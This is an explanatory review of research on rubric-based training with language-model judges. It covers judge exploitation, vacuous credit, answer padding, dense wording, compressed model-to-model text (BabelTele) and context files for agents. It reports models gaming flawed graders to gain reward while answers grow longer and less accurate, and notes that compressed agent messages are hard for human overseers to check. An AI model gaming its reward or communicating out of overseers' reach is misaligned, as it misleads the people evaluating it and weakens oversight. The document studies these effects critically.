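To track judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the training judge gave credit at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

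$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum w_k\, N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and the sums run over all criteria and prompts. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science.

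Part of the rise may come from the judge's random errors, which account for more of the new credit once a model makes few real gains. But the training judge's scores also diverged from the panel's. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini, the training judge's scores were highest around the end, while the panel's score peaked at 0.38 about halfway through and then fell to 0.36. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and then fell to 0.28. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, HealthBench scores reached 0.32 and stayed there.

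The four runs produced 53,447 mistaken credits. In 36 percent of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but did not state, or stated without the required explanation. In the remaining 29 percent, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the precise claim. These errors favour answers that mention many things briefly.

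The panel is also an imperfect standard. Medical and science experts had labelled about 3,200 judgments in each subject, all of answers by older GPT-4 models. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. So when the panel disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B, it isn't clear which is right.

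A model might learn to list everything because it isn't told which facts the grader checks for, and mentioning more facts is one way to guess. When the researchers put the medical rubric in the untrained model's prompt, the panel scored its answers 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. Some of this gain is copying, since many criteria state the fact they check for, but the model still loses many points without the rubric because the prompt doesn't specify which facts to include.

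Mahmoud and colleagues used this difference to make a warning sign that does not require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability that the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. Within each run, this probability correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97), so it can show when a model has stopped learning to write what the rubric asks for.

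### A rubric that asks for more and more

Better judging didn't solve the problem. On 500 medical prompts, the panel compared the untrained model with the version that GPT-OSS-120B had helped to train. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. Excluding ties, a majority of the panel switched from the trained model to the untrained one on 304 of 432 prompts without the rubric, and switched the other way on 8.

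The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The table shows their average ratings, with the changes on HealthBench questions in the last column.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
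| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria in the 500 rubrics by what the judge had to check. *Presence-based* criteria, which are met when the answer includes something, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which are met when the answer avoids errors or other unwanted content, carried 8.6 percent.

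The trained model satisfied 42.5 percent of the presence-based criteria by weight, up from 27.6 percent, while the figure for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where the figure rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. A model can add such a disclaimer to any medical answer without knowing anything about the illness.

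Presence-based criteria can still reward useful content. About half of all the weight went to specific claims, such as that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A student who asked about that would want the claim in the answer. The category also includes some criteria that have little to do with adding content, such as using clear language without jargon. So the 90.2 percent does not measure how much of the rubric rewards padding.

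The trained model's extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims. When answers to the same prompt were compared across stages of training, those that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). The scale for factual correctness counts errors, so a longer answer can lose marks even if each claim is as reliable as before. The extra errors are also a problem for readers. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has a 60 percent chance of containing no errors, and one with thirty claims has a 21 percent chance.

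No people judged these comparisons. The experts had checked only how well models grade single criteria. The prompt for the judges without the rubric also favoured the untrained model, because it told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Human doctors might have disagreed with those judges. The clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues tended to choose longer answers, though this doesn't show that longer answers helped them treat patients better.

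The cause is also uncertain, because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric to see whether its answers stayed short. They note that the effects are milder on HealthBench, where presence-based criteria carry only 76.1 percent of the weight. The balance of the HealthBench rubrics can't explain why the ratings fell less there, because the same trained model answered both sets of questions and the judges who gave the ratings in the table saw no rubric. The questions are a likelier reason, since the trained model's answers to them were also much shorter, at 3,444 characters.

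### Credit for empty assurances

Some items earn points without containing what the criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, without asking the question or giving a schedule, but the judge marks the criterion as satisfied.

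Fan and Yoon use the term *vacuous credit* for a high score on a criterion when the response entirely lacks the required information or action. They found it in responses with empty assurances, generic safety advice and defensive qualifications. These are also the easiest items to add to a list, because they suit almost any question.

To measure the problem, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two versions of each, one with only the content required by the criterion removed and one with only generic statements removed. GPT-4o mini still gave credit to 82.0 percent of the answers without the required content, and GPT-5.4 mini to 69.8 percent. For the answers without generic statements, the rates were 93.1 and 95.0 percent, respectively. If GPT-5.5 made the cuts properly, most of the credit did not depend on the required content.

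One mistaken award can make GRPO reinforce a bad answer. Suppose four answers to a prompt deserve scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.5, so training should make the last answer less likely. If that answer gets 0.3 of undeserved credit, its score becomes 0.7 and the average rises to 0.575. Training now makes the worst answer more likely and the two that deserved 0.5 less likely.

*MetaRubric* addresses this by having the judge give three marks for each criterion and counting only the lowest. The marks cover whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it. The method also tightens loose criteria, changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", for example, and lowers the reward for padded answers.

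Models trained this way were 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate on PubMedQA, a set of research questions with expert answers, than models trained with GRPO and a fixed judge. They beat the best of the other training methods by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Each result comes from a single run, so differences that small may be noise.

### Playbooks for agents

Language models may need more text than people do. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often benefit from concise generalisations, while language models do better with long, detailed "playbooks" and can pick out the relevant parts themselves.

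One method builds a playbook for an agent from experience. One model attempts tasks, a second draws lessons from the successes and failures, and a third adds those lessons to the playbook as short entries. The method also counts how often each entry helped or misled the agent. Agents using these playbooks did 10.6 percent better on average than agents using competing methods.

The most striking evidence for long playbooks comes from an accident in a test of a different method, in which a model rewrote all its notes after each task. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent achieved with no notes.

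This shows that a bad summary can do harm, but not that a good short file would have done worse than the long one, which improved accuracy by only 3 points over having no notes. Length alone didn't produce a large gain in other tests either. Giving an agent as many worked examples as would fit raised its average score on the same benchmark from 42.4 to 46.0. The playbooks were also not simply exhaustive, because the method removes duplicate entries. No people used the playbooks, so the contrast with human readers is an assumption.

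### Context files for coding agents

Many software projects include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads when it starts work. The file typically gives an overview of the project and explains how to build and test it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents with and without such files on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less well-known ones.

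Files written by a language model lowered success by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others. Files by the projects' own developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also made the agents 20 to 23 percent more expensive to run.

The agents acted on the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, and GPT-5.2 did 14 to 22 percent more reasoning when given a generated file. An agent that follows every instruction has to do more work, including work the task doesn't need.

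Project overviews in context files do not seem to have helped agents find relevant code. Most of the generated files had an overview, as did eight of the twelve projects' own files, but agents given these files did not reach the relevant code in fewer steps. One agent, running on GPT-5.1 mini, took longer because it searched for the context file and reread it, even though the text was already in its prompt. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what the project doesn't already explain elsewhere, such as an unusual convention.

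These results don't directly show that shorter files are better. File length had no significant effect, and all the projects used Python, which models handle well. The tests also checked only whether the code worked, so they would miss any benefit to the code's style or security. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study reporting that these files made OpenAI's Codex agents more efficient.

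Skill files give a clearer sign that agents can have too much documentation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without files that people had prepared and checked. The files raised the success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. The gain depended on how much documentation came with the task:

| Documentation | Gain in percentage points |
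|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 |
| Standard length | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 |
| One skill | 18.0 |
| Two or three skills | 19.0 |
| Four or more skills | 10.1 |

Each task came with its own skill files, so these figures compare different tasks as well as different amounts of text. Tasks with comprehensive documentation may have been harder to help with. *SoK* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the benchmark, scores rose 18.8 points with detailed files and fell 2.9 points with comprehensive ones. Comprehensive files did badly in both versions, but the results for detailed files differed.

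Skill files lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because a file prescribed one correct but heavy procedure with no guidance on when a simpler one would do. Li and colleagues advise authors to write down details that the agent can't work out for itself rather than aim for complete coverage.

The playbooks may have worked for the same reason. An entry that records how an agent failed in a particular environment gives the model information it didn't have, whereas an overview of a project's folders repeats what it can find by looking. If so, an agent benefits from items that are new and useful to it, and gains nothing from exhaustiveness alone. Agents generally followed the files' instructions and did more testing and reading, but they didn't solve significantly more tasks. This fits poorly with the claim that models can pick out what is relevant by themselves.

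### Overload and checklists

People can hold less in memory than agents, and a long list may hurt them even more. Students who heard a physician give 28 pieces of information forgot roughly 20 of them, even when the physician used headings. On Planorama, trivia plans with more steps were associated with worse results.

Adding facts can also make the important ones harder to use. In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007), Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues found that people comparing hospitals understood the comparison better when it omitted the less relevant information. Extra reasons can even weaken an argument. In *When Three Charms but Four Alarms* (2014), Shu and Carlson found that three positive claims about a product made the best impression on people who knew the message was meant to persuade them. A fourth claim made them more sceptical. The study measured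 impressions, so it doesn't show how many reasons people can understand or use.

A full list can help people when forgetting one item is dangerous. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through simulated emergencies such as cardiac arrest. Each team used a checklist for some emergencies, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the others. The teams missed 6 percent of the critical steps with a checklist and 23 percent without one.

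Evidence from real operations is mixed. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced a 19-item checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate fell from 11 to 7 percent. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) examined 101 hospitals in Ontario and found that the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent after checklists were introduced, a difference that could be due to chance. The hospitals may not all have used the checklist properly.

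A surgical checklist and a shotgun answer are both long lists, but experts chose the checklist's items because leaving one out can kill a patient, and the surgical team already knows how to carry them out. In the formula for whether an item is worth reading, the benefit $b$ of a checklist item is so large that even a small chance of needing it justifies the few seconds it takes.

The same reasoning can justify an extra warning, in an answer about resetting a router, that the reset will erase the owner's custom settings, because the warning takes three seconds to read and can save an evening's work. A list of fourteen possible causes of the fault is of little use to someone who is already resetting the router.

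## Dense and technical wording

A text can also have too few words. This (invented) sentence gives the same instructions as the two-sentence router guide, in 21 words instead of 46:

> Router plugged in, paperclip the rear reset ten seconds to power-light blink, allow a two-minute restart, then join via underside-label credentials.

A language model could probably answer questions about the reset equally well from either version. This one is *dense*, meaning that it packs a lot of information into each word, so many people would have to read it twice to understand it. It is also *technical*, meaning that it uses terms only some readers know. Rereading wouldn't help somebody who doesn't know that "credentials" means the network's name and password.

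Recent models use several dense constructions more often than people do in comparable texts, and models can handle reading text that is far denser still. Few studies have tested how much this density hinders human readers, so the effect is mostly inferred.

### How a sentence becomes dense

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, measure the information in a word by its *surprisal*:

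$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the word $w_t$ given all the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of information, and a word with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits.

Suppose a clause follows "The owner knew" a quarter of the time, and one in eight of those clauses begins with "she". In "The owner knew that she was wrong", "that" marks the start of the clause and carries 2 bits of information, and "she" carries 3. In "The owner knew she was wrong", "she" carries all 5 bits. People seem to avoid concentrating information in one word like this. According to research cited by Clark and colleagues, speakers are more likely to include an optional "that" when the words after it are harder to predict.

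Clark and colleagues counted several constructions that save words or put more strain on a reader's memory. The examples in the table are invented.

| Construction | Dense version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked nouns (three or more in a row) | router reset button location | where to find the button that resets the router |
| Relative clause without "that" | the button the paperclip fits | the button that the paperclip fits |
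| Noun used as a verb | paperclip the button | press the button with a paperclip |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | the router forgets your password | the router no longer has your password |
| Long dependency | The light beside the socket on the back blinks. | The light blinks. It is beside the socket on the back. |
| Rare word pair | a blink-confirmed reset | a reset that the blinking light confirms |

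A *dependency* is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. In the first version of the sentence about the light, "blinks" comes seven words after "light", so the reader has to remember the light until then. In the second version, the verb follows immediately.

Earlier experiments, which used other sentences, linked these constructions to slower reading or other signs of extra effort. Clark and colleagues didn't test readers on the sentences the models wrote, and many of those look easy. Their examples of a relative clause without "that" include "the job you hate" and "one of the best genres you could pick", which few people would have to read twice. A high count of these constructions therefore suggests that a text may be harder to read, but it doesn't show how much harder.

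### What recent models write

Clark and colleagues collected text from fourteen models, nine of them at or near the frontier in 2026. Twelve of them each held ten conversations with a simulated user, about topics such as renting a home or getting a first dog. The nine strongest also fixed bugs in five software projects and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner. All fourteen wrote essays for seven assignments given to American school students.

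Compared with the students' essays, the essays by all nine leading models contained more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects with verbs for living things. In conversation, most of the nine also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than film and television subtitles do. (The researchers compared dependencies in sentences of similar length, since a long sentence has room for longer ones.)

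Neither collection of human writing closely matches the model-written text. The study used only highly rated student essays, but the students were in grades 6 to 12, so essays by adults might also contain rarer word pairs. Subtitles mostly record conversations between characters, who seldom explain questions such as whether renting wastes money.

The round-trip translation test avoids this problem by comparing a model's sentences with paraphrases of them. After translation into Japanese and back, text by almost all the leading models contained fewer rare word pairs, and most of the other dense constructions usually became rarer too. Relative clauses with "that" became more common. Translation tends to produce common phrasing, but this doesn't fully explain the changes, since text by two small Llama 3.1 models and the base version of Olmo 3 changed little.

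The changes under translation were smallest for the base version of Olmo, which has only learned to predict text, larger for the version trained to follow instructions, and largest for the version trained to reason. This suggests that the density comes from the later stages of training, but Olmo is only one family of models, and a technical fault gave the reasoning version a different background instruction in its conversations and essays.

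Newer models do not always write more densely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of the three settings). In eight of these, the plausible ranges for the two models did not overlap. Clark and colleagues don't know what changed between the two models, but they take the lower scores as a sign that developers can reverse the trend.

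### A price on every word

Training on human preferences tends to make answers longer, so it probably doesn't cause compressed wording. Clark and colleagues suspect the cause is training in mathematics, code and reasoning, which rewards correct results whether or not anyone can follow the text. Limits on how much text the model can handle at once would then favour shorter wording.

They tested part of this explanation on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one sentence. If the description said that "he" mailed "a book" to "the kids", the model could write "He mailed the kids a book" or the slightly longer "He mailed a book to the kids". The reward for a sentence $y$ in response to a description $x$ was

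$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\,f(y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly, $f$ is 1 if it has the right format, and both are otherwise 0. $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. With a penalty of 0.01, a correct sentence of ten tokens scores 0.90 and a correct sentence of nine scores 0.91. The difference is tiny, but the shorter of two correct sentences always scores higher. Training used GRPO, as in the rubric experiments.

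In half of the 24 training runs, a second penalty, with strength $\beta$, discouraged the model from drifting away from its original word choices. The two penalties balance when

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$$

where the odds are the probability of the short version divided by that of the long one, before and after ideal training, and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens saved. Suppose the original model uses each version half the time and the short one saves one token. With the study's $\beta$ of 0.04, a price of 0.01 per token raises the share of the short version to 56 percent, and a price of 0.1 raises it to 92 percent. Without the second penalty there is no balance, so even a very small price can keep pushing the model towards the short version for as long as training lasts.

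The results broadly followed this pattern. With a token penalty of any size and no second penalty, the model left out the optional "that" more than 98 percent of the time in phrases such as "the book (that) the professor wrote" and "knew (that) the answer was wrong". With the second penalty, its preference for the short versions rose more gradually as the token penalty increased. With neither penalty, its use of the short versions varied by chance between runs, from never to always.

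The model also began to drop "that" in constructions it had not practised, such as "was sure (that) the door was locked". Of four less closely related choices, only one changed. The model became more likely to write "the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house", but only without the second penalty. It became no more likely to shorten "in order to catch the train" to "to catch the train".

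A penalty on tokens can make a model drop optional words even without any instruction to write densely. This doesn't show that the same thing happened to the leading models. The trained choices also didn't include stacked nouns or nouns used as verbs, and omitting "that" can leave ordinary English, as in "the book the professor wrote". The result does suggest a risk in correcting for length during training, because the penalty applies to a useful "that" as much as to padding.

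### Fewer words, more time per word

Dense text may take less time to read overall even if each word takes longer. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, estimated total reading time and time per word for news articles and for rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The prompt asked the model to give the same facts in different words. It refused to rewrite four of the 500 articles, which left 496 pairs.

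The reading times are estimates from a separate model trained on eye-tracking records of people reading newspaper articles, a novel and encyclopedia-style texts. The model predicts how long the average reader looks at each word, including any time spent rereading it.

| Average per article | Human original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 511.2 | 496.4 |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
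| Predicted time per word (milliseconds) | 229.9 | 233.4 |
| Predicted total time (seconds) | 117.1 | 115.6 |

At the original pace, reading about 15 fewer words should save roughly 3.4 seconds. But the extra 3.5 milliseconds spent on each remaining word adds back about 1.7 seconds, half the saving.

Cekini and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between conciseness and the effort each word requires. In their data, the more a rewrite shortened an article, the more the predicted time per word tended to rise (correlation −0.46). But some of this rise could be arithmetic. If a sentence has five short words that take 150 milliseconds each and five long words that take 300, the average is 225. Removing two of the short words raises the average to 244, although no word has become harder and the whole sentence takes less time. The rewrites did use rarer words on average, but removing common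 words such as "the" would also produce that result.

The rewrites were also easier to predict, with an average surprisal 6.5 percent lower than that of the originals. This can be compatible with the rare word pairs that Clark and colleagues found, because a word can be rare after its immediate neighbour and still be easy to guess from the passage. Clark and colleagues looked at sequences of two or three words, while Cekini and colleagues used a small language model that takes in more of the preceding text. News rewrites may also differ from long conversations, where the dense constructions were more noticeable.

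No person read these articles for the study. When Cekini and colleagues tested the prediction model on human-written texts, its estimates were off by an average of 15 to 16 milliseconds per word, over four times the difference between originals and rewrites. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out across 496 pairs, but a systematic error on text written by language models would not. Such an error is possible because the prediction model was trained only on human writing. Even if the estimates are right, a difference of 1.5 seconds in two minutes is too small to matter much, and it doesn't measure comprehension.

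### Text that only has to work for models

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to compress documents for "another equally intelligent LLM", without requiring that people be able to read the result. They told the models to use the most compact words from any language, as well as symbols and emojis. They call the compressed text BabelTele. In one example, a long court judgment became a short mixture of Chinese characters and English abbreviations, with Greek letters for the parties and a house emoji for the disputed property.

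University students answered fewer questions correctly from BabelTele than from the original passages, and found it harder to read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate on the same material, ten passages with three questions each.

BabelTele is also very hard for models to predict. Llama 3 8B had a *perplexity* of about 10 on the original passages, 11 on a readable summary, and 177 on the compressed versions. A perplexity of 177 means that predicting each token was roughly as hard as choosing among 177 equally likely ones. A text can therefore be very unlike ordinary language and still be usable by a model.

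In the main result, BabelTele preserves 99.5 percent of a text's meaning, measured by accuracy on questions, at 27.9 percent of its original length. Results depend heavily on which model writes the compressed text and which model reads it. The table shows the percentage of 214 questions that each of four models answered correctly from the original texts and from the versions compressed by each model.

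| Reader | Original | GPT's version | Claude's version | Gemini's version | Kimi's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 94.4 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 83.2 | 70.6 |
| Claude | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 84.1 | 76.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 88.3 | 77.1 |
| Kimi | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 79.1 | 68.7 |

Claude lost almost no accuracy when it read GPT's compressed version or its own. Kimi lost 24 points when it read its own, so a model can't always use text it has compressed itself. On another set of documents, Gemini removed over 95 percent of the text and GPT about 75 percent, so some of the lost accuracy may come from missing content rather than obscure wording.

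Dense text can also make a model reason for longer. DeepSeek's model used 473 reasoning tokens per question with the original passages and 2,493 with Kimi's compressed versions. GPT used only slightly more with its own compressed text than with the originals, 65 tokens compared with 59. Zhu and colleagues suggest that readers need more reasoning when compression has made the evidence incomplete or hard to find, and they saw similar increases with other compression methods.

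Giving up readability doesn't always gain much. In a test of agents' memory of past conversations, Gemini answered 64.8 percent of questions correctly with the full text, 62.5 percent with BabelTele and 61.1 percent with ordinary summaries of about the same length. BabelTele's advantage over summaries was larger on transcripts of city council meetings, especially under strong compression. Two agents that exchanged messages in BabelTele used 39 to 44 percent fewer tokens and kept at least 96.6 percent of their usual score.

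Such savings could be worthwhile for messages that only models read. But anyone who later has to check what the agents told each other will be reading the kind of text the students struggled with.

### Clear to whom?

Technical terms save words when readers know them. "Nephritis," for example, replaces "inflammation of the kidneys." In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults without medical training. Of these, 83 percent were familiar with depression as a health topic, but only 6 percent were familiar with nephritis. In the rewriting study, reward models chose answers with added jargon more than twice as often as people did, but that result doesn't show whether the jargon affected people's understanding.

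Specialists don't necessarily object to more complex words. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from research papers about language technology. The revisions generally used longer words that people learn later in life. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 of the originals with their revisions, and two of them judged each pair.

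On a scale from −2 (strongest preference for the original) to 2 (strongest preference for the revision), the average was 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement, and close to zero for authenticity and trustworthiness. This preference for the revisions is modest, and many of the prompts had asked GPT-3.5 to improve clarity or similar qualities. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and its revisions contained fewer compounds than the originals, so they are not good examples of the dense style that Clark and colleagues describe. Nobody tested whether the researchers understood the revised passages better.

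Lay readers can also rate model-written text highly. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes a plain-language summary with each review. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, thirteen assessors, eleven of them laypeople, rated summaries written by ChatGPT and by people, but were not tested on them. ChatGPT's summaries had a median readability score two points higher. Assessors found their level of detail satisfactory 49 percent of the time. When they did not, they mostly found the summary too superficial, so some of the gain in readability may have come from leaving things out.

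Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which people rated human-written and model-written plain-language summaries similarly but understood the human-written ones better. This is the most direct evidence that a model's summary can seem as good as a person's but teach readers less. The study doesn't identify the cause, which could be dense wording, missing explanations or a poor choice of facts.

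Chan and colleagues got a more favourable result with summaries tailored to each reader. Fifty people without medical training first read three expert-written Cochrane summaries. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it wrote a summary based on the review's abstract and their conversation. After each summary, participants answered comprehension questions selected by medical experts. They scored an average of 0.70 points higher with the tailored summaries and also rated them more highly.

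The wording of the summaries may not explain this gain. Participants had already discussed the subject with the chatbot, which gave them extra time on it and a chance to clear up anything they didn't know. Everyone also read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped, although scores showed no steady rise within either half. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, only the 50 who finished all three were included, and they may have been unusually motivated. A fairer test of wording would give everyone the chatbot conversation and then randomly assign the two kinds of summary.

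Simpler wording also helps most when readers know little about the topic. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compares expert-written summaries at three levels of complexity. Readers who were least familiar with the topic rated the simplest version 1.49 points easier to read than the most complex one, while the two more familiar groups rated it 0.78 and 0.70 points easier. In *Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI*, community readers valued reduced jargon and explicit explanations of technical terms.

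Simplifying a text can also introduce errors. In *Know Your Audience*, 7.5 percent of the summaries written by GPT-3, a much older model, added incorrect information, and 4.2 percent reversed the direction of a finding. A reader could answer every question about such a summary correctly and still be wrong about the research. Comprehension tests therefore need to check answers against the original study as well as the summary.

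## How training amplifies these features, and when it has helped people

A developer who wants a better router guide can have a model write a hundred drafts and keep the one that a model reader scores highest. Training repeats a similar process many times, each time making the writing model more likely to produce texts like those that scored high. If the reader's scores give slightly too much credit for bullets, the winning draft will probably have more bullets than most. It will probably also have better instructions, since those raise the score too. Which effect is larger depends on how much the drafts differ in their use of bullets and in the quality of their instructions.

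Training on scores from language models has repeatedly amplified surface features. But in one large trial, people understood texts better when a model had simplified them using a prompt tuned with model graders.

### When the best-scoring draft is worse

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, each draft has a quality $q$ (how clear and correct its instructions are) and an amount $f$ of some surface feature. The model reader's score is $s$, and the benefit to people is $h$:

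$$s = q + bf, \qquad h = q - cf$$

The reader overvalues each unit of the feature by $b$, and each unit costs people $c$. Assume that $q$ and $f$ are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero across drafts. The expected benefit of a draft with score $s$ is then

$$E[h \mid s] = \frac{\text{cov}(h,s)}{\text{var}(s)}\,s = \frac{\text{var}(q) - bc\,\text{var}(f)}{\text{var}(q) + b^2\,\text{var}(f)}\,s$$

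The best of $n$ drafts scores $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean on average, where $m_n$ is 0.56 for two drafts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Its expected benefit is therefore

$$E[h_{\text{best}}] = m_n\,\frac{\text{var}(q) - bc\,\text{var}(f)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(q) + b^2\,\text{var}(f)}}$$

An average draft has a benefit of zero, so picking the highest-scoring draft harms people when $bc\,\text{var}(f)$ exceeds $\text{var}(q)$. Drawing more drafts makes the effect larger but never changes whether it is helpful or harmful. The table uses $b = 0.5$, $c = 0.3$ and a standard deviation of 1 for quality.

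| | sd(*f*) = 1 | sd(*f*) = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| var(*q*) − *bc* var(*f*) | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| Benefit of the best of 2 | +0.43 | −0.11 |
| Benefit of the best of 10 | +1.17 | −0.30 |
| Benefit of the best of 100 | +1.91 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the best of 100 | +2.24 | +1.39 |
| Feature in the best of 100 | +1.12 | +6.26 |

In the second column, the winner still has better instructions than the average draft, but it has so much more of the feature that people are worse off. The reader's bias is the same in both columns, so a small bias matters most for features that are easy to vary. A writing model can easily add ten bullets or three paragraphs, but finding a clearer way to explain the reset is harder.

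Selection can also become harmful as the writer improves. Once every draft gives correct instructions, they differ little in quality, and the reader mostly chooses between them by form. If the feature's standard deviation is 1, selection starts to harm people when the standard deviation of quality falls below 0.39.

The same condition applies to training. Suppose training penalizes drift from the original model with strength $\beta$, using a penalty like Clark and colleagues'. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of each answer by $e^{s/\beta}$. Under the assumptions above, this changes the expected benefit by $(\text{var}(q) - bc\,\text{var}(f))/\beta$.

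*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a more general rule that doesn't require normal distributions. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the original model's answers, it is positively correlated with $e^{s/\beta}$. Under weak pressure, this happens when answers with the behaviour score higher on average than answers without it. Under strong pressure, the result depends mostly on the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose half of the original model's answers use bullets. Answers without bullets all score 1, while half of those with bullets score 0 and half score 1.8. Answers with bullets average only 0.9, so weak pressure makes them slightly rarer. Under stronger pressure, with $\beta = 0.5$, their share rises to 72 percent.

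Rare answers can cause the same reversal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with two common answers, each with a probability of 49 percent, and a bad answer with a probability of 2 percent that gets the highest reward because of a spurious feature. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks informative in an ordinary sample. Choosing the highest-reward draft would select the bad answer only 4 percent of the time with two drafts, but 87 percent of the time with a hundred.

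In the illustration, every unit of the feature also does the same harm, but the first example in a real explanation may help and the tenth may get in the way. Quality and form are not always independent either, since good answers often need more words.

### Length under early reward models

Length is the oldest well-studied case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train small Llama models on three kinds of task, each with a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. The comparisons came from human annotators for web questions, user votes for technical questions, and a language model for dialogue.

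To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target. Twelve simulated annotators, all running on OpenAI models, then compared the trained models with the starting model.

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
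|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

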